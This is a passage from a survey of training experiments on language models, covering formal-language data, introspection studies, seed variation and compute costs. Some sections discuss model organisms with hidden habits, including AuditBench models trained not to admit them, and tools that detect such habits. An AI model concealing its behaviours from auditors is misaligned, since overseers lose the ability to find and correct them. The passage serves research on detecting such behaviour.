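| Expected error when forcing | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Extra examples help with both automata, yet someone who selects datasets would conclude that they do harm.

### Forcing an exact count

The simplest way to force a count is to keep generating datasets until one has exactly *N* occurrences, but the chance of success falls exponentially as *N* moves away from the automaton's usual count. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues therefore devised the *binning semiring*, a way of adding and multiplying lists of probabilities instead of single probabilities. Position 0 holds the probability of no occurrences, position 1 the probability of one, and so on, and the last position holds the probability of all higher counts.

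The method combines alternative paths through the automaton by adding their lists position by position. It combines consecutive parts of a path by multiplying their lists so that the counts are added together. For example, if the first part of a string contains zero or one occurrence with probabilities (0.5, 0.5), and the second part with probabilities (0.8, 0.2), the whole string contains zero, one or two occurrences with probabilities (0.4, 0.5, 0.1).

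Applying this to the whole automaton gives the probability of every count. The sampler first divides the *N* occurrences among the strings at random, in the right proportions. It then generates each string symbol by symbol, adjusting the probabilities at each step for the number of occurrences still needed. The researchers found this about a hundred times faster than generating and discarding datasets.

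Forcing the count keeps the mix of automata and the total number of strings fixed, so extra visits to a parity state tend to mean longer parity strings or more of them. The measured effect of the count includes the effects of those changes.

### What changed when they forced the count

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers with about 128,000 weights each. They measured error by the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the automaton's probabilities for the next symbol, *p*, and the model's, *q*:

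*Σ p(symbol) log [p(symbol) / q(symbol)]*

It is zero when the two agree. They calculated it separately for each state or symbol.

In the automaton with the parity branch, they varied the transition probabilities and trained ten models of each type on every 500-string dataset, keeping the best. As they forced more visits to the ODD state, the transformer's error there levelled off, while the LSTM's fell to about a tenth of it. This matches the earlier evidence on parity and shows how the gap grows as visits to ODD increase. Because they kept only the best of ten runs, the results show what each architecture can reach at this size, but not how reliably it does so.

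The reversal appeared in a larger experiment with 952 random automata, each with 50 states and 10 symbols. On 97 of these, forcing a chosen symbol to occur more often lowered error. When the number of occurrences was only observed, error first rose with the number, peaked at around 250 and then fell. Datasets with so few occurrences are rare, and the automata that produce them happen to be easier to learn.

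In a third experiment, they kept the layout of one 40-state automaton fixed and varied only its probabilities. The two methods still gave different results at most of the eight states shown, and at three of these the results differed by roughly a factor of ten or more when there were few occurrences. But they forced the counts for only 10 sets of probabilities and observed the counts for 400, so some of the difference may come from which 10 they drew.

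The same problem can arise with natural text. When researchers plot the grammar scores of published models against how often a construction appears in each model's training corpus, they are selecting among existing corpora, and those rich in the construction may differ in other ways. Filtered-corpus experiments like Misra and Mahowald's avoid this problem because they change the construction's count within a single corpus.

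### Training on a formal language first

Formal languages can also serve as training material for models of English. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained transformers briefly on a formal language, then on ordinary text, to see which structures would help the models learn English. They call the first phase *pre-pretraining*. The model keeps its weights between phases, so two runs can use the same architecture and English data and differ only in their weights when training on English begins.

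They expected a language to help if it had two properties. It should have hierarchical structure, as sentences do, and it should be definable in *C-RASP*, a small programming language based on counting earlier symbols. Anyone can convert a C-RASP program into a working transformer, and other research had linked C-RASP to generalisation to longer strings. They compared four languages:

| Language | Example | Hierarchical | Definable in C-RASP |
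|---|---|---|---|
| One kind of bracket | ((())) | yes | yes |
| 64 kinds of bracket, properly nested | ([{}]) | yes | no |
| 64 kinds of bracket, pairs may cross | ([{])} | yes | yes |
| A string followed by its copy | 123123 | no | no |

The models, which had 160 million weights, then trained on about 665 million tokens of web text. Those trained first on crossing brackets predicted that text with the lowest error, followed by those trained first on nested brackets. Both languages helped more than an equal amount of extra web text in the first phase, while copying did not help. Random strings made the models worse, so not just any early training helps. The benefit was greatest after 500 steps on crossing brackets or 1,000 on nested ones, and shrank with further steps.

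These results support the first condition better than the second. Crossing brackets, unlike nested ones, are definable in C-RASP, but they had a statistically significant advantage only on a test of repeating lists of words from earlier in a text, so Hu and colleagues call their evidence for the second condition modest. The grammar results also complicate the first condition, because all four languages raised accuracy on BLiMP, including copying, which has no nesting. Hierarchy therefore can't be the only thing that helps with grammar.

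A model with a billion weights also benefited from training on crossing brackets first. It matched the final error of ordinary training on 1.6 billion tokens while using 33% fewer tokens, and its grammar was better. Attention heads that formed during the bracket phase remained important for its grammar scores, so it evidently reused something it had learned from brackets. This is the most direct evidence in this area that formal languages are relevant to natural ones. However, starting on nested brackets brought no consistent gain in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, so we can't conclude that brackets supply whatever bias children have.

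### From small artificial languages to natural text

Altabaa and colleagues tested directly whether results on formal tasks carry over to large language models. They used each of seven theories of what transformers can do to classify 19 tasks as easy or hard. They then compared these predictions with the performance of small transformers trained on each task and of five pretrained language models that had to answer without written reasoning.

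C-RASP's predictions were the most accurate, matching 16 of 19 results for small transformers on strings of the training length, but only 12 of 17 for the language models. A theory that treats transformers as shallow circuits able to count matched 10 of 19 and 4 of 17. This theory only sets an upper limit on what transformers can represent, so it predicts that nearly everything is easy.

The two kinds of model also failed on different tasks. Small transformers learned majority and generalised to strings eight times as long as those in training, while the language models failed on long strings. The language models could tell whether a graph contained a given connection, which the small transformers learned only after the researchers gave them more detailed feedback. The language models differ from the small transformers in size, data, tokens and training recipe, so a result about a small transformer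 may not apply to GPT-5. When GPT-5 could reason in writing, it solved most of the tasks, including parity, at lengths of up to 128.

Parity is also an unusual task because changing any one symbol changes the answer, whereas whether an English verb should be singular usually depends on only a few words. Hahn and Rofin suggest that transformers generalise well to the extent that real data have this kind of limited sensitivity to changes in the input. Transformers' trouble with parity is therefore weak evidence that they will have trouble with grammar. It matters more for tasks in which every symbol can change the result, such as tracking a long series of on–off switches.

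The specific numbers are unlikely to hold for English either. Nothing suggests that 250 occurrences is a special number for an English construction, and Snæbjarnarson and colleagues trained each architecture at only one size. Their models also learned from the automaton's exact probabilities at every step, which no corpus of English provides. Confounding is a problem in English too, but it is harder to remedy there, because researchers would need software to label each construction before they could control how often it occurs.

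## What does training an existing model further reveal?

Researchers can also fine-tune a trained model and test it again, which takes far less compute than pretraining a new one. Liu, Schwartz and Smith did this to find out why models failed challenge tests, and many researchers now do it to find out what a model can do.

How much the extra training may change varies widely. In an *adapter*, the most common light method, the original weights stay fixed and training sets only a small addition to them. For a weight matrix *W*, the addition is the product of two thin matrices:

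*W′ = W + UV*

If *W* has 5,120 rows and 5,120 columns, then *U* has 5,120 rows and *r* columns, and *V* has *r* rows and 5,120 columns. The number *r* is the adapter's *rank*. The table shows how many numbers each method adjusts for one such matrix. For comparison, it includes a linear probe that maps 5,120 activations to one of nine answers.

| Method | Numbers that training adjusts | Where they act |
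|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 46,080 | outside the model |
| Adapter of rank 1 | 10,240 | inside the model |
| Adapter of rank 8 | 81,920 | inside the model |
| Full fine-tuning | 26,214,400 | inside, starting from trained weights |
| Training from scratch | 26,214,400 | inside, starting from random weights |

The location of the adjustable numbers matters more than their count. The probe has more of them than the smallest adapter, but it can't change anything the model does, whereas the adapter's effects pass through all the later layers.

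If *f* is the original model, fine-tuning on new data *D′* produces

*f′ = T′(f, D′, s′)*

When *f′* passes a test that *f* failed, the extra training was clearly enough to make the model pass, but it is much less clear how much *f* contributed. The original model may have had the ability without using it, in which case training *elicited* it, or *D′* may have *installed* something new. Both can also happen together, because an ability needs information and a route by which that information reaches the output, and a model may have the information but lack the route.

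This ambiguity constantly arises in research on *introspection*, meaning a model's accurate reports about itself. Such a report is useful mainly if it draws on the model's own workings, but fine-tuning can also teach a model to report correctly by other means.

### Models without special training

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) measured models' grammatical preferences by comparing the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences of a minimal pair, and by asking it questions such as which sentence was better English. If a model can introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match another model's.

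But a model's answers could match its own probabilities better than other models' probabilities merely because both reflect the same training. Song and colleagues therefore controlled for how similar the models were. Their 21 open models included some very similar ones, such as OLMo models that differed only in their random seed.

The analysis covered 294 pairs on which the models did not all agree. The correlation between answers and probabilities never exceeded 0.25, even when both came from the same model. With similarity between models taken into account, models had no advantage in predicting themselves. In a second experiment, models judged which of two words better continues a text, and the result was the same.

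Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Me, Myself, and π*, using tasks such as predicting a given word of the model's own response. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). The comparison did not control for similarity between models, so it doesn't answer Song and colleagues' objection.

Both studies compare a model's reports with its behaviour. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) changed a Claude model's internal state and checked whether its report changed too. Lindsey made a vector for the concept *dust* by recording the model's activations for a prompt like "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. Lindsey then added this vector to the activations while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought.

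A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then identified the concept. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models reported one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" can't explain the result.

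Newer models may do better or worse than Opus 4.1. Base models showed no net success once Lindsey subtracted false alarms, so the fine-tuning that turns a base model into an assistant seems to matter, even though it wasn't aimed at this task. A model "without special training" has usually had a lot of other training that could elicit or install introspection.

### A second model as a control

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour. For example, a model might continue "Near the summits of Mount" with "Fuji". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask it what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The right answer is *u*, and the model has to answer without reasoning in writing.

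Fine-tuning on 30,000 such examples raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. The test prompts came from datasets not used in training, though the questions covered the same properties. This gain alone shows only that a model can learn to predict itself, because 30,000 examples contain a lot of information about how the model behaves, and anyone might learn from them.

Binder and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the same examples of the first model's behaviour:

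| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Both models show the advantage, so it can't come from one model being better at the task in general. A shortage of examples doesn't explain it either, because GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples.

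They also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about GPT-4o itself. On new prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so the model can't have been merely repeating what it had learned about itself in the first round.

Song and colleagues point out that GPT-4o and Llama differ in many ways besides which one is predicting itself. A stricter control would use a close relative of the model being predicted. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself through *self-simulation*, in which it internally works out its response to the prompt and then reads off the second character. A close relative would give similar responses, so it could predict the original model in the same way. If self-simulation is the mechanism,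 the model uses the answer it would normally give as evidence, without observing how it produces that answer.

The failures fit this explanation. The models couldn't predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, and a whole review is too long to work out before answering. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would give in when a user questioned its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%. Training on self-prediction didn't consistently help with other tests of self-knowledge either.

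Naphade and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can also produce some self-prediction. They used an adapter to train Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to give a chosen label as the first or second word of each response. They then asked it questions it hadn't been trained on, such as "What will my first word likely be?", and it predicted its labels better than it had before training.

This is weaker evidence of self-knowledge than it sounds. The researchers restricted the answers to the 50 labels used in training. The model may have learned only to produce a particular label whenever a particular question appeared in the prompt. Asking something unrelated about the same prompts would test this.

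### Reports about randomly chosen preferences

To ask about the reasons behind a choice, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chooses between two options of one kind. Macbeth, for instance, chooses between condos. Every option has five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and its score is

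*score = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ω₅a₅*

where *aᵢ* is the value of an attribute on a common scale and *ωᵢ* is a random weight between −100 and 100. The character takes the option with the higher score. Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices per character and never showed them the weights. They estimated the weights each model actually used from its new choices, and asked it in separate conversations to state them.

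The stated weights correlated with the weights in use at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for the smaller model. The original models' answers to the same questions correlated with the weights in use at only 0.10 and −0.01, so common sense about condos helped little. After the researchers fine-tuned the models on correct reports for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

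That second round used only 50 examples, and because the weights were random, they contained no information about the characters in the test. The extra training could have taught the models *how* to report, but what they reported about Macbeth must have come from the earlier training on choices.

The training also carried over to preferences that the models already had. The correlations for these preferences rose from 0.46 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.70 (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026, *Can LLMs Introspect?*). This is some of the best evidence that training on reports can improve more than just the trained task.

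It leaves open the possibility that the models also stored a separate description of Macbeth's tastes when they learned to choose for him. In that case, their reports could be accurate without depending on the process that makes the choices.

### Do the report and the decision share a mechanism?

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a separate description by examining the models' internals. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3 models and trained adapters on the choices alone. After 1,000 steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with the weights it was using at only 0.25. By step 3,000, the two correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83. The reports became accurate late in training, even though the training data contained no examples of reports.

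Atkinson and colleagues switched off the adapter layer by layer to see what had changed. The later checkpoint seemed to store the preferences five or six layers earlier than the first one did. They suspect that the model already had a mechanism for putting such information into words, and that this mechanism could use the preferences only if they appeared in an early enough layer.

They then trained a 14-billion-weight model that had not learned to report accurately when training could change all 40 of its layers. When they let training change only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became markedly more accurate. Someone who had only tried training all the layers might have concluded that the model was too small. The model and the choices were the same, so the difference came from which weights training could change.

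For the main test, they estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to the choices and how much to the reports. This gives two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, which they compared by

*similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)*

The similarity between two lists is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if they are unrelated. The experiment covered 32 pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned the same character's choices, but only one reported them accurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate models and 0.08 for the others.

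They also activated only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect. Both results suggest that the accurate reports drew on the same stored preferences as the choices, rather than on a separate description.

However, all 32 accurate models were built on the step-3,000 checkpoint and all 32 inaccurate ones on the step-1,000 checkpoint, so the experiment compares only two points in a single training run. The researchers also chose that run's settings from 15 candidates partly because they led to accurate reports, so the result doesn't show how often training on choices has this effect. The two groups' scores overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that their method can't classify an individual model.

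The low score at step 1,000 also depended on the test. When the researchers let the model reason before reporting, its early reports were comparatively accurate. Apparently the model already had the information but needed to reason to access it.

### How little training is enough?

If a very small change produces accurate reports, the model probably had most of the ability already. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) use this argument in *Introspection Adapters*. They made hundreds of fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a known habit, such as mentioning tidal pools in any context or playing down fire risks. They then trained one adapter that makes every version describe its own habit, and applied it to versions it had not been trained on.

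The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were given extra training not to admit them. An AI investigator using the adapter identified the habit 59% of the time, compared with 53% with the next-best tool. The adapter itself correctly described the habit at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

In a smaller model, a rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the full adapter's performance. Adding one fixed vector to the activations of one layer raised the rate of correct descriptions to 2.4 times the baseline. The vector was the same for every habit, so the details of each description had to come from the rest of the model. This is good evidence that training elicited at least part of the ability.

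Other results fit less well with the explanation that the adapter simply switched on a general ability, because the kind of habit should then matter less. Training on seven categories of habit instead of one raised the smaller model's success on new habits in those categories from 20.5% to 64.4%. On AuditBench, its success rose from 1.9% to 10.0% with five categories and then levelled off. The adapters also often described habits from their training set in models that didn't have them. Shenoy and colleagues do not claim that their adapters produce introspection in Binder and colleagues' sense.

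Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to locate injected concepts. They injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which sentence it was in, so guessing would score 10%. They avoided yes-or-no questions because, in the 8-billion-weight model, injections raised the probability of "yes" just as much when the question was whether humans can breathe underwater.

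| Model | Average before training | Average after | Best setting before | Best setting after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | 9.6% | 60.6% | 15.4% | 100% |
| 3 billion | 14.4% | 34.7% | 100% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 16.8% | 28.3% | 100% | 100% |

The averages cover many injection layers and strengths. The two larger models could already locate the injection at some setting, so training mainly widened the range of settings at which they succeeded. The smallest model did little better than chance at any setting, which makes installation more plausible there. (The 100% scores before training need checking, because elsewhere the paper gives peaks of about 65% and 88% for these models on a version with only five sentences.)

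Hahami and colleagues also report transfer to an untrained task, in which the model had to identify which of two sentences had received the stronger injection. The smallest model's average rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing. Some settings reached 100%, so the model must have done worse than chance in others. A general ability to judge injection strength would not be expected to produce such uneven results.

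### The sceptical case

Singh and colleagues argue that introspection in a strong sense requires more than accurate reports. The report must depend on internal states in a way that nobody could reproduce from the input alone, which they call *privileged access*. It must also come from a representation *of* those states, which they call *second-order computation*. A simple rule could output "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large. The rule would be accurate and have privileged access, but it would lack second-order computation because it wouldn't represent the state as a state.

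Fine-tuning could install such a rule. Singh and colleagues cite a Qwen2.5 model that, after being trained to detect injections, caught 95.5% of them with no false alarms. They accept that results like this show what training can induce, but they test only models without special training.

One of these tests re-examined a task in which models predicted labels that the researchers had derived from the models' own activations. The labels described how strongly a model relied on a learned fact when the prompt contradicted it. Llama 3 70B predicted the right one of three labels 46% of the time, and Gemma 3 27B 48% of the time. Probes that received only the names in the question, with no information from the models' later layers, scored 50% and 57% respectively, so success on this task is not evidence of privileged access.

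In another test, the researchers told models in the prompt that they were obsessed with a certain concept, but injected nothing. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had detected real injections, often reported injections here too. The models couldn't tell the two cases apart even when the researchers offered "manipulated text" as a separate answer. They may report an injection whenever they detect anything unusual.

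Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, count anomaly detection as a form of introspection, not an alternative to it, if the model's report depends on an internal change and doesn't just translate that change into words. They injected concepts at one of ten positions in a fixed text and let the model answer "none". Three models without special training named the right position in 44–66% of trials on average, though only on concepts selected because the models located them well.

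Two of their controls bear on Singh and colleagues' alternative explanations. Random vectors of the same size did not produce correct answers, so the models weren't just detecting large activations. Writing the concept's word at one position, without injecting anything, did not lead the models to report that position either. But an odd word is a much milder disturbance than an instruction to be obsessed, so this second control doesn't overturn the earlier result.

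Zou and colleagues also found that a group of 32 attention heads in the middle layers influenced whether a model reported a change, and that one or two later heads influenced which position it named. These models already had a mechanism linking internal changes to reports before anyone trained them for the task. This supports the view that training elicits an existing ability in models of this kind, but it is little evidence about the 1-billion-weight Llama.

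### What probes can read and models can report

A model might fail to locate an injection because no trace of it reaches the end of the prompt, or because the model doesn't turn the trace into an answer. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) distinguished these causes by giving a linear probe and the model the same task at successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B. There were nine sentences to choose from, so guessing would score 11.1%.

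After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, the probe located 98.3% of the injections, while the model's own answers were at chance. In the released base model, the probe scored 99.1% and the model 89.6%. The probe reached 37.2% even with random, untrained weights. A strong injection evidently leaves a trace that the architecture can carry forward without training. Finding the altered sentence may therefore require little more than reading an obvious signal, so success doesn't show that a model can report on its reasoning.

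The gap between probe and model reflects more than what the model fails to use. The probe learned from 288 labelled examples, while the model received none. The researchers also chose the injection layer and strength at which the finished model answered best, so earlier checkpoints might have done better with a different layer or strength. The finished model scored only 37.7% when they injected at layer 6 instead of layer 0.

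OLMo's reports improved during ordinary pretraining, without the later fine-tuning that seemed necessary in Lindsey's experiment. The two results are compatible because finding an injection that the prompt says may be there is easier than deciding whether one has occurred and identifying it.

If probes find a trace of the injection even in random networks, then probably the smallest Llama already had one and fine-tuning connected it to the model's answers. Fine-tuning therefore shows that a model of that size can learn the skill, but not whether pretraining had already built most of that connection.

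Fine-tuning OLMo's checkpoints could help settle this for OLMo. Researchers could train the same small adapter on each checkpoint, including the one with random weights, and count how many examples it needs before the model reports reliably. If the finished model needed 20 examples and the random one never succeeded, the adapter would be drawing on something pretraining had built. If both needed thousands, it would be more likely that fine-tuning had installed the ability. Running several seeds per checkpoint would show whether the difference was larger than the ordinary variation between fine-tuning runs.

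## How far do training experiments generalise, and what do they cost?

A training experiment uses particular models, but researchers usually want conclusions about a whole model family. The success rate *p(A, D)* pools over seeds while the architecture *A*, the data *D* and the training recipe *T* stay fixed. A claim about a family has to cover variation in those as well:

*p(family) = average over A, D and T of Pr over s [ M(T(A, D, s)) ≥ τ ]*

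Training one model with five seeds gives an estimate of the probability inside this average for a single combination of *A*, *D* and *T*. Another hundred seeds would make the estimate more precise but would give no information about a model twice the size or a different learning rate. The average also depends on how much weight each combination gets, and there is no natural way to weight all possible learning rates. Reporting each combination separately is therefore usually more informative.

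Biderman and colleagues want researchers to decide which kinds of variation a claim should cover and then test the claim across them. Researchers often overlook variation in language. Many studies of "language models" use models trained on text that is at least 90% English, so strictly speaking their conclusions are about English models.

### Where runs differ

Sellam and colleagues studied gender bias in the MultiBERTs, the same 25 models in which Chen and colleagues found no link between attention heads and grammar. They built each model into a system that works out who a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. Accuracy hardly varied with the seed (62.6% ± 1.2). They measured bias as the correlation between the system's gender preferences for each occupation and the real share of men and women in it. This correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, so someone with a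 single BERT could have reported almost no bias or a strong one. Some of the variation came from the small classifier on top of BERT, but the pretraining seed also contributed a lot.

They then trained each model a little longer on text with pronouns such as *he* and *she* randomly swapped. The average correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.26. The scores before and after overlapped, but comparing each model with its own earlier version made the effect clear (p = 0.001).

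The choice of test items is another source of chance. Sellam and colleagues also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text, and these had an average correlation of 0.19. To check whether the difference from 0.26 could be luck, they repeatedly resampled their seeds and occupations with replacement and recalculated the difference, which gave p = 0.132. When they resampled only the seeds and kept the 60 occupations fixed, p was 0.005. The 25 seeds were therefore enough to detect a difference on these 60 occupations, but the test set was too small to show that it would hold for others.

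Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained enough models to see the whole distribution of scores. In one experiment, they trained models on the question-formation task with 80 seeds per condition. The training questions fitted both the rule about the main verb's auxiliary and the rule about the first auxiliary, while other training sentences favoured one rule or the other. When 10% of those other sentences favoured the main-verb rule, the models split into a group that scored 0% on questions where the two rules give different answers and a group that scored 80–100%. Even when all of those other sentences favoured the main-verb rule, some runs learned the wrong rule.

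Model size affected the split. When 90% of the sentences favoured the main-verb rule, three-layer models clustered around 70%, while most six-layer models scored 100% and some scored 0%. The larger models had learned to apply a rule consistently, but some had learned the wrong one.

Overall loss may not reveal such a split. In another experiment, the researchers took the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights in 80 different ways, and continued training on news mixed with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of models scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format, while the other scored 25% (the level of guessing) or more. Yet the training losses of both groups formed a single smooth cluster. The 80 models shared most of their pretrained weights, so fully independent runs might vary more.

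### Where runs agree

Choshen, Hacohen and colleagues (2021), in *The Grammar-Learning Trajectories of Neural Language Models*, found that models learn grammatical patterns in much the same order. They measured each model's accuracy on the 67 BLiMP tests and correlated these lists of accuracies between models. After 10,000 training steps, the lists were already very similar for four tiny GPT-2 models with different seeds. GPT-2 Small and the tiny version correlated above 0.9 at equal perplexity. The two also agreed on most individual sentence pairs (κ = 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Changing the training text made more difference than changing the seed, but the effect shrank as training went on.

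Four seeds of a very small model provide little evidence about how much results vary between seeds. A correlation over 67 paradigms would also stay fairly high if two models disagreed sharply on one or two of them. Some of the agreement may come from BLiMP itself, since misleading word pairs could make the same paradigms hard for every model. That can't explain all of the agreement, because models that predict each word from the previous four did not follow the same pattern.

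*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) compared circuits in Pythia models of different sizes. A *circuit* is the smallest part of a model that reproduces at least 80% of the whole model's performance on a task. One task was to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with *Mary*. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, some attention heads copied the right name and others made the repeated name less likely. The name-copying heads formed after 2 to 8 billion tokens of training, whatever the model's size.

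Individual heads were less stable. In the 160-million-weight model, head 6 of layer 4 suddenly stopped copying names after 30 billion tokens. Other heads compensated, and the model's overall method stayed the same. Claims about this kind of head hold across a 17-fold range of model sizes, but one about head 6 would not generalise to later checkpoints of the same run.

Tigges and colleagues had only one training run per model size, all on the same data, so they could not show how circuits vary with the seed or the corpus. They also warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

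The fifty runs by van der Wal and colleagues varied in both seed and size. Probes for seven properties, such as parts of speech and sentiment, improved along similar curves at all five sizes, with an average correlation of 0.99. But this figure pools easy and hard properties and early and late checkpoints, so it may be high largely because every model improves with training and the same properties are easy for all of them.

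These findings conflict less than they seem to. Repeating the right name constantly helps a model predict ordinary text, so nearly every run learns to do it. Both rules fit the ambiguous training questions equally well, so which rule a run learns depends more on chance.

### When the recipe matters more than the seed

Seeds are the easiest source of variation to study, but not always the largest. One example comes from tests of interpretability tools, in which researchers train a *model organism*, a model with a known hidden behaviour, and check whether a tool can find it.

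Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 such models from two base models with about a billion weights each. Each model had one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods. Six used one of three kinds of data, with or without unrelated text: sample conversations, documents that conveyed the habit indirectly, or pairs of better and worse answers. In the seventh, they built the habit into preference data of the kind the model's developers had used, instead of adding a separate training stage at the end.

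A stronger habit is easier to detect, so the researchers adjusted the training until models with the same habit showed it about equally often, mostly within six percentage points. The tools' success still varied widely. One tool, an *activation oracle*, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On average, it led to the right habit 41.1% of the time for directly trained models, 16.3% for models that had learned the habit by imitating a trained model's answers, and 10.8% for models with the habit built into their preference data. The ranking of methods also changed from habit to habit and sometimes between base models.

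Changing the order of the training data made little difference, but the researchers tested only three orders, and only for the cake habit. The tools rarely found that habit anyway, so the scores had little room to vary. In these experiments, a study with many seeds but only one training method could have produced a precise result that did not hold for the other methods.

Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, suggest one reason for the differences. They re-examined 19 of these models and found that some training methods had damaged the models' general abilities. Two models showed the cake habit equally often (71%), but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation. The *logit lens*, a tool that translates activations directly into words, revealed more about a model's habit when the model did better on a test of general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The 19 models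 covered three habits, so some of this correlation may come from differences between the habits.

A second comparison avoids that problem. Wang and colleagues took 80 models that other researchers had trained to follow hidden decision rules, and retrained the base model on the same rules using pairs of better and worse answers. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities improved most. Matching models on one behaviour therefore doesn't seem to make them comparable in other ways. The 59% success rate of Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on AuditBench may depend partly on how the benchmark's creators trained its models.

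### How many runs are enough?

If the true success rate is *p*, then *n* independent runs all succeed with probability *pⁿ*. This is below 5% whenever *p* is below 0.05^(1/*n*), so if all *n* runs succeed, 0.05^(1/*n*) is a lower bound on the success rate with 95% confidence. The table also shows the probability that a problem affecting one run in ten would not appear in any of the *n* runs.

| Runs, all successful | Lower bound on the success rate | Chance of missing a problem that affects 10% of runs |
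|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 73% |
| 5 | 55% | 59% |
| 10 | 74% | 35% |
| 25 | 89% | 7% |
| 59 | 95% | 0.2% |

A single failure lowers the bound more when there are few runs. The bound falls from 55% to 34% if one of five runs fails, and from 89% to 82% if one of 25 fails.

Misra and Mahowald used three seeds per condition, which is also few for comparing two conditions. Even if a change to the corpus has no effect, all three altered runs will score higher than all three unaltered runs in one experiment out of 20, on average. With five runs per condition, this happens in one out of 252. Three seeds can be enough when the difference is much larger than the usual variation between runs, but measuring that variation well takes more than three seeds.

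The number of runs should depend on the claim. One successful run can show that an architecture can learn something, but it takes dozens to show that it nearly always does. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 to 250 models of each size in their arithmetic experiments, which was possible because each run took at most two to six hours on one graphics processor.

### What a run costs

A common rule of thumb for training a transformer is

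*operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*

To predict a token, the model uses each weight in about one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule leaves out part of the cost of attention, which grows with the length of the text. It gives these estimates:

| Training | Parameters | Tokens processed | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
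| GPT-2 Small, 20 passes through 100 million tokens | 124 million | 2 billion | 1.5 × 10¹⁸ |
| One MultiBERT | 110 million | 262 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁰ |
| All fifty runs of van der Wal and colleagues | 14 to 410 million | 300 billion each | 1.2 × 10²² |
| A 70-billion-parameter model, 15 trillion tokens | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Training the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, takes about four million times as many operations as training GPT-2 Small. A chip that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second would train GPT-2 Small in about four hours and the larger model in 2,000 years. An experiment that compares two corpora with 25 seeds each would take nine days on that chip with GPT-2 Small and 100,000 years with the larger model. Developers use thousands of chips at once, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

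Running a finished model takes far less compute than training it because the weights don't change. It takes about 2 × parameters × tokens operations, or 1.4 × 10¹⁷ for a million tokens with the 70-billion-parameter model. That is less than a tenth of the compute needed to train GPT-2 Small once, though the large model needs much more memory. This difference in compute is why researchers mostly study learnability in small models and use static probing on deployed ones.

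Sharing models also reduces the computation that later studies need. Training the 25 MultiBERTs took about 43,000 chip-hours, or about 1,728 each, and anyone can now download and test them. Researchers can use such collections to study variation between seeds without training any models themselves, but they can't study the effects of changes to the training data that the creators did not make.

### From small models to large ones

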